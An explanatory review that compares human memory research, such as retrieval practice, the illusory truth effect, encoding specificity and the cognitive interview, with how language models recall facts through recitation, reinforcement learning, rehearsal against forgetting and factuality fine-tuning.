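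Henkel's *Erroneous Memories Arising from Repeated Attempts to Remember* (2004) examined what such gains consist of. People saw some pictures and only imagined others, then tried several times to recall them. They recalled more items over successive attempts, but they also more often claimed to have seen pictures they had only imagined. Counting only correctly recalled items would not have revealed this increase in errors. People's willingness to report doubtful memories also matters, because those urged to keep trying may start to guess.

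### Repeated statements seem truer

Repetition can make a false statement seem truer even to people who didn't produce it. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first demonstrated this illusory truth effect in 1977, when they had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for statements that appeared in every session, true or false, but not for new ones.

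The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily people process a statement. A familiar statement is easier to read, and people treat that ease as a sign that it is true. This shortcut is often reasonable, since people probably hear more true statements than false ones about most everyday matters.

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition raised people's truth ratings of false statements, even ones that contradicted facts they knew. Psychologists had long assumed that the effect occurs only when people don't know the answer. The researchers showed people statements, had them rate the truth of repeated and new ones, and later tested what they knew. Someone who knew that Scots wear kilts could still find the statement "A sari is the name of the short, pleated skirts worn by Scots" more believable the second time.

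People still gave the right answer on the knowledge test, so the higher ratings don't mean that repetition replaced the stored fact. Fazio and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge a statement by how familiar it feels without checking it against what they know. A person can also rate a statement higher without fully believing it, for example by moving from "definitely false" to "probably false".

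### Cues at the moment of recall

Practice improves later recall by changing the memory. A cue can improve recall immediately, without earlier practice, by helping a person retrieve an existing memory.

Tulving and Thomson demonstrated this in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory* (1973). Their procedure had four steps:

1. People studied target words alongside loosely related ones, such as "cold" alongside "ground".
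2. They saw new words that were closely related to the targets, such as "hot", and wrote down what these brought to mind. They often wrote target words, including "cold".
3. They marked which of the words they had just written came from the original list. They recognized only about a quarter of the targets.
4. They saw the original cues again, including "ground", and recalled nearly two-thirds of the targets.

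People therefore failed to recognize words they could recall a few minutes later. Recognition is normally easier than recall, but here "ground" was a better cue than the word "cold" itself. Tulving and Thomson concluded that a cue works if people stored it together with the memory, a principle they called encoding specificity. "Hot" is closely related to "cold", but it played no part when people learned the list.

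The researchers gave no feedback and did not show the list again, so the missing words must already have been in memory. Cueing and practice overlap in everyday life, because recalling something with a cue also makes it easier to recall later.

Police can use the same principle when they interview witnesses. In the 1980s, the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview. The interviewer asks a witness to picture the original surroundings and recall how they felt at the time, to report every detail however minor, to go through the events in a different order, and to describe the events from another person's viewpoint. The first instruction applies encoding specificity most directly, because the surroundings were part of what the witness stored.

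Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues tested the cognitive interview in *Eyewitness Memory Enhancement in the Police Interview* (1985). Students watched films of violent crimes, and experienced officers interviewed them two days later. The students gave about 41 correct and 7 incorrect details in a cognitive interview, compared with about 29 and 6 in a standard one. In both types of interview, roughly 83–85% of the details were correct.

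If witnesses had only become more willing to guess, that share would probably have fallen, so the interview seems to have helped them recall more of what they had stored in memory. Memon, Meissner and Fraser's review of 25 years of research, *The Cognitive Interview* (2010), also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. Those extra errors still matter in a criminal case, because one wrong detail about a face or a car can lead police to the wrong person.

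## Whether the human findings carry over to language models

Good evidence shows that people remember material better later if they recall it than if they reread it. Recitation also raises language models' accuracy on closed-book questions. But the human finding can't explain that gain in a model that someone is only prompting, because reciting facts isn't comparable to recalling them in that case, even though the two look alike.

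### What retrieval practice changes

Retrieval practice works by changing a person's memory, and its advantage over rereading can take days to appear, as it did for Roediger and Karpicke's students. A prompted model answers seconds after reciting, with its weights unchanged and the recitation still in its context window, like a student tested immediately with their notes available. The recitation has no effect if the same question is asked in a new conversation, so there is no delayed benefit.

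The comparison with rereading fails too. The students reread a passage that contained the answers, while a model that gets a closed-book question twice rereads only the question. Giving the model a correct passage to read would be a closer equivalent. Sun and colleagues did this with Codex, which scored 13 points higher than it did with its own recitations. That fits Roediger and Karpicke's test after five minutes, where students who reread the passage also did better than those who practiced recalling it.

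### Cueing as a closer comparison

Recitation is more like the cues in Tulving and Thomson's experiment, which helped people recall words immediately. Similarly, Ma and Hewitt suggest that recalling Australia's major cities, and then capitals built for the purpose, may help a model recall that Canberra is the country's capital. Factual priming is the best evidence that models benefit in this way.

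Cueing doesn't fully explain the effect of recitation, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash got most of its single-attempt improvement from "Let me think." repeated many times, which isn't a cue to any particular fact. A model also writes its own cues and can get them wrong, whereas Tulving and Thomson chose cues that they knew people had studied with the target words.

The cognitive interview produced more correct details without lowering the share that were correct, which suggests that it aided recall and didn't just encourage guessing. In Zhao and colleagues' SimpleQA results, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered far more questions with thinking on, and the share of its answers that were right went from 30% to 32%. For GPT-5, that share rose from 45% to 74%, so thinking seems to have aided recall too. Even with thinking on, though, Gemini was far less accurate than the witnesses, who were right about five times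 out of six.

### Witnesses who invent details

When an interviewer pressed people to invent details about a film, they later remembered some of those details as real. By analogy, a model that invents facts under pressure to answer may come to treat them as true. The trace in which gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to being fairly sure of that year looks like an example.

However, the causes differ. The witnesses trusted an invented detail because they had lost track of its source. When gpt-oss-20b began to give 2005 as certain, its first, tentative mention of that year was still in its context window. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma favored a visible earlier answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own.

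The harm also doesn't last as it does in a witness, because starting a new conversation completely removes what the model invented. Both analogies become more accurate when developers train a model on its own writing, because training changes the weights.

### Rewarding correct answers

Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved recall only slightly, by about 1 point for GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. They then trained that model on TriviaQA with reinforcement learning. The model attempted each question eight times, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An attempt scored 1 if it matched the reference answer exactly, 0.5 if it contained the reference answer among other words, and 0 otherwise, with a small deduction for bad formatting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, judged after a second model extracted one answer from each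 response.

| Test | Before training | After training on its own successful traces | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 63.8 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 31.5 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 26.0 | 27.6 |
| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Reinforcement learning raised the TriviaQA score by 9.9 points, but the gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA was not statistically significant. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose by 27.1 points, mostly because the model learned to answer without extra words. This could also explain the statistically significant rise in exact matches on SimpleQA, from 1.8% to 3.3%.

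Ma and Hewitt doubt that the reasoning itself improved. The traces became slightly longer, but the trained model often just gave the right answer sooner. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then settled on "Abdul Hamid". The trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Columbia University's summary of the study, *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, suggests that the model may have learned to recognize when it doesn't need to reason at length.

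Training can improve recall without written reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions directly and rewarded them for correct answers. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 30.2% to 46.4%, and the other two models gained 13 and 14 points. There was no clear gain on SimpleQA. The researchers had removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models weren't just repeating answers they had learned during this training.

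One or two answers from the trained models were often about as likely to include a correct one as 16 or 32 answers from the untrained models. With 256 answers each, the difference mostly disappeared. Training therefore seems to have raised the probability of correct answers that the models could already produce. Some of those answers may have reflected partial knowledge that the models were less likely to state before training.

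### How this differs from a test with feedback

Reinforcement learning resembles a practice test with feedback, because the model attempts an answer and learns from the result. But people who get feedback usually see the right answer, while the model gets only a score. If all eight attempts score zero, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing. A very hard question is therefore more like a test without feedback, which Rowland found to be no better than restudying when people recalled half the material or less. That could explain why training did so little on SimpleQA, where the models were rarely right before training.

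Another difference is that retrieval practice mainly strengthens the material a person practices, whereas Yang and colleagues measured gains on facts that the models had not practiced. The models' improvement is more like getting better at quizzes in general than like learning a list of Swahili words.

The reward also gives no credit for abstaining. Suppose one of the eight attempts is exactly right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average score is 0.125, so the right answer is 0.875 above average, while the wrong answers and the abstention are 0.125 below it. Training then makes the abstention less likely, just like the wrong answers. If the reward deducted a point for each wrong answer, in line with the scoring Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, the average would be −0.625. The abstention would then be above average and become more likely. Ma and Hewitt report neither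 abstentions nor stated confidence, so the rise in accuracy doesn't show that the trained model is more honest about what it can't recall.

### Writing facts for another model to use

Ying and colleagues trained the recitation step more directly. Their method has two stages:

1. The model receives a question and up to ten related statements that don't contain the answer. It writes additional facts that could connect them to the answer. A separate model, which the training leaves unchanged, answers from the statements and the new facts, and the first model earns a reward if that answer is right.
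2. The first model then learns to answer the questions itself, using written reasoning.

The second model never changes, so any improvement in its answers must come from the facts it receives. On three sets of questions that combine several facts, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 24.4% when answering directly. The average rose to 31.3% after the first stage, when the unchanged model answered from the new facts, and to 33.1% after the second stage, when the trained model answered alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning with reasoning reached 27.1%. The first stage also helped without the related statements, raising closed-book accuracy on one set from 24.2% to 30.0%.

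It is less clear that the added facts came from knowledge the model couldn't otherwise reach. GPT-4o judged that 80–96% of them, depending on the model, did not follow from the statements in the prompt. This rules out copying but not invention, since an invented fact wouldn't follow from the prompt either.

Ying and colleagues therefore took correct facts that the trained model had written, such as a link between a film and its director, and removed one part. Untrained models of up to 72 billion parameters supplied a missing last part less than 27% of the time, compared with 35.2% for the trained 7-billion-parameter model. The untrained models were much better at supplying the first part or the relation between the first and last parts, so Ying and colleagues infer that these models had stored much of the knowledge. They conclude that direct prompting could not retrieve more than half of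 the facts.

This supports their explanation but doesn't settle it. A model can often guess the relation between a film and a person without knowing anything about either. The test also favored the trained model, because that model had written the facts, yet it could reproduce only about a third of them on request. Some of the facts may have been lucky guesses. The reward wouldn't discourage guessing, because it depends only on whether the final answer is right.

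### Practice against forgetting

A model forgets only when training on new material changes its weights, so the closest equivalent of a week's delay is a period of further training. Developers can reduce the loss by mixing in old training text, and *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) found that a 10% share was enough to preserve a substantial amount of earlier knowledge. But developers don't always have the old text, so some have the model write a substitute.

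*Continual Learning for Generative AI* (2025), a survey, describes one version called self-synthesized rehearsal, which dates from 2024. A model writes new examples of earlier tasks, the latest version of the model refines them, and clustering selects which ones to train on. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues used a simpler method. They gave Llama 3.2 1B only the marker that begins a text, and it wrote passages resembling its original training data. They then trained it on a hardware design language while penalizing changes in its predictions on those passages. This almost eliminated the drop in its scores on science and general knowledge. The method worked less well in small models that had little capacity left for new information.

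The protection can extend beyond what the model practices. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) taught Qwen3-4B a new task and measured its accuracy on four older tests. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average without practice, but rose by 1.1 points when the model also trained on questions and answers it had written for four other tests. Training on real examples from those other tests worked about as well.

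This kind of rehearsal can preserve a fact the model has stored, and presumably its errors too, but it doesn't help the model recall a fact it couldn't recall before.

In *TELLME*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the testing effect. They trained one copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on financial news with quiz questions and answers after each article, and another on the articles alone. They then trained both copies on medical texts. The score on financial tests fell by 0.9% for the copy trained with quizzes and by 5.7% for the other, and the copy trained with quizzes finished 3.15 points ahead.

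About half of that lead already existed before the medical training. Both models got worse at predicting financial text, another measure of forgetting, by almost the same amount. The quizzes also contained information that wasn't in the articles, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers. The model learned from these answers without first attempting its own, so the method is closer to studying worked examples than to retrieval practice. Quizzes that a 3-billion-parameter model wrote for itself raised its financial score almost as much as GPT-4o-mini's quizzes did, but Kim and colleagues didn't test whether that gain lasted through later training.

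Repeating the same sentence during training works poorly. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B, one after another. After training on a single repeated statement per fact, the model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts, compared with 46% after training on 24 varied examples per fact, such as rewordings, questions and consequences.

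The difference came mostly from how the model learned the later facts. The model recalled an early fact about equally well however it had learned that fact, but much less well after repetitive training on later facts. Some of these early facts were still partly stored. When the model could no longer use a fact to answer any question, the original statement typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained from training.

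### Training a model on its own answers

Developers can also fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to make it more factual, but doing this with correct reference texts can backfire. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than facts that fit what they already know. Once models have learned the unfamiliar facts, they may hallucinate more about things they knew before.

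A model's own text has the advantage of being familiar, but some of it is false. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared ways of choosing training data. In one test, three models wrote biographies, and a probe of their hidden states removed claims that were probably false. If no claims survived, the training example became a statement that the model didn't know much about the person. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B.

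| Training text | Supported claims | Claims per biography | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia introductions | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Its own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Its own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The model became more accurate when trained on its own filtered text than when trained on Wikipedia, even though the Wikipedia text contained fewer errors. Both versions gave answers of similar length and abstained at similar rates, so shorter or rarer answers don't explain the difference. Compared with the untrained model, though, the best version became more honest partly by saying much less. Its supported claims per biography fell from about 19 to 8, and its unsupported claims fell from about 44 to 2 or 3. The probe also needed some labeled examples, so the improvement depended partly on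 outside help.

Training a model on its own answers, without a filter or a reward, can make it more confident without making it more accurate. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on those answers, and repeated the cycle five times. They tested the model on 600 other multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%. Its confidence matched its accuracy at first but ended 4.9 points above it. Accuracy on the most confident fifth of its answers fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. This resembles what happened to the students whom Shaw and McClure questioned repeatedly, although here the increased confidence spread to questions the model hadn't practiced.

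Such overconfidence isn't inevitable. If *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*, and the training answers are random draws from the model's own probabilities, the average push on the weights is

Σ *p*(*y*) ∇ log *p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇ 1 = 0,

where ∇ is the direction of change in the weights. Pushes toward different answers cancel out on average. In the experiment they didn't cancel, because the model trained twice on each answer and a common setting excluded its less likely words. When Sumit and colleagues removed both features, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed the same over the rounds they measured, though they ran this version only once. So it wasn't the model's own text as such that raised its confidence, but going over a single sample of it repeatedly.

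### False recitations that become stored

Reinforcement learning creates another risk because it usually rewards the whole reasoning trace for a correct final answer, so training can also make any false statement in the trace more likely. Atmakuru and Goyal tested this in six open models. They collected false statements from rewarded traces and turned each one into a multiple-choice question with three other false options. They compared how often the model chose the statement from the trace before and after training on that trace.

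The models chose these statements 4.8 percentage points more often after training. For false statements from questions outside the training set, the average change was only 0.2 points. The effect persisted when training continued, and it was almost as strong for statements that the model had retracted later in the same trace. When "none of the above" was the correct option, the models chose it 7.2 points less often than before training.

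An increase of 5 points is modest. The true answer wasn't among the named options, so the test doesn't show that models would then choose the false statement over the truth. It also doesn't show how often they would make the statement unprompted in an ordinary answer. But false statements are common in these traces, so small effects could add up.

This is the closest parallel to the film experiment, in which witnesses were more likely to remember an invented detail if the interviewer had confirmed it. The reward acts as the confirmation, but it is given for the final answer and reinforces the false detail only because both are in the same trace.

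The effect was strongest on hard questions. If only one attempt in eight is right, its score is 0.875 above average, compared with 0.125 for each right attempt if seven are right, so training reinforces everything in that one attempt's trace much more. But Yang and colleagues found that training on hard questions improves recall the most. Questions that the models had failed in all 128 attempts before training made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on those alone produced 83% of the improvement from training on the full set.

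Developers could penalize false statements in the trace, but checking every sentence takes a lot of work. The penalty might also discourage a model from considering a wrong candidate before rejecting it, which is often useful in math. Rewarding direct answers, as Yang and colleagues did, avoids the problem because the model recites no facts for training to reinforce, though a lucky guess still gets the full reward.
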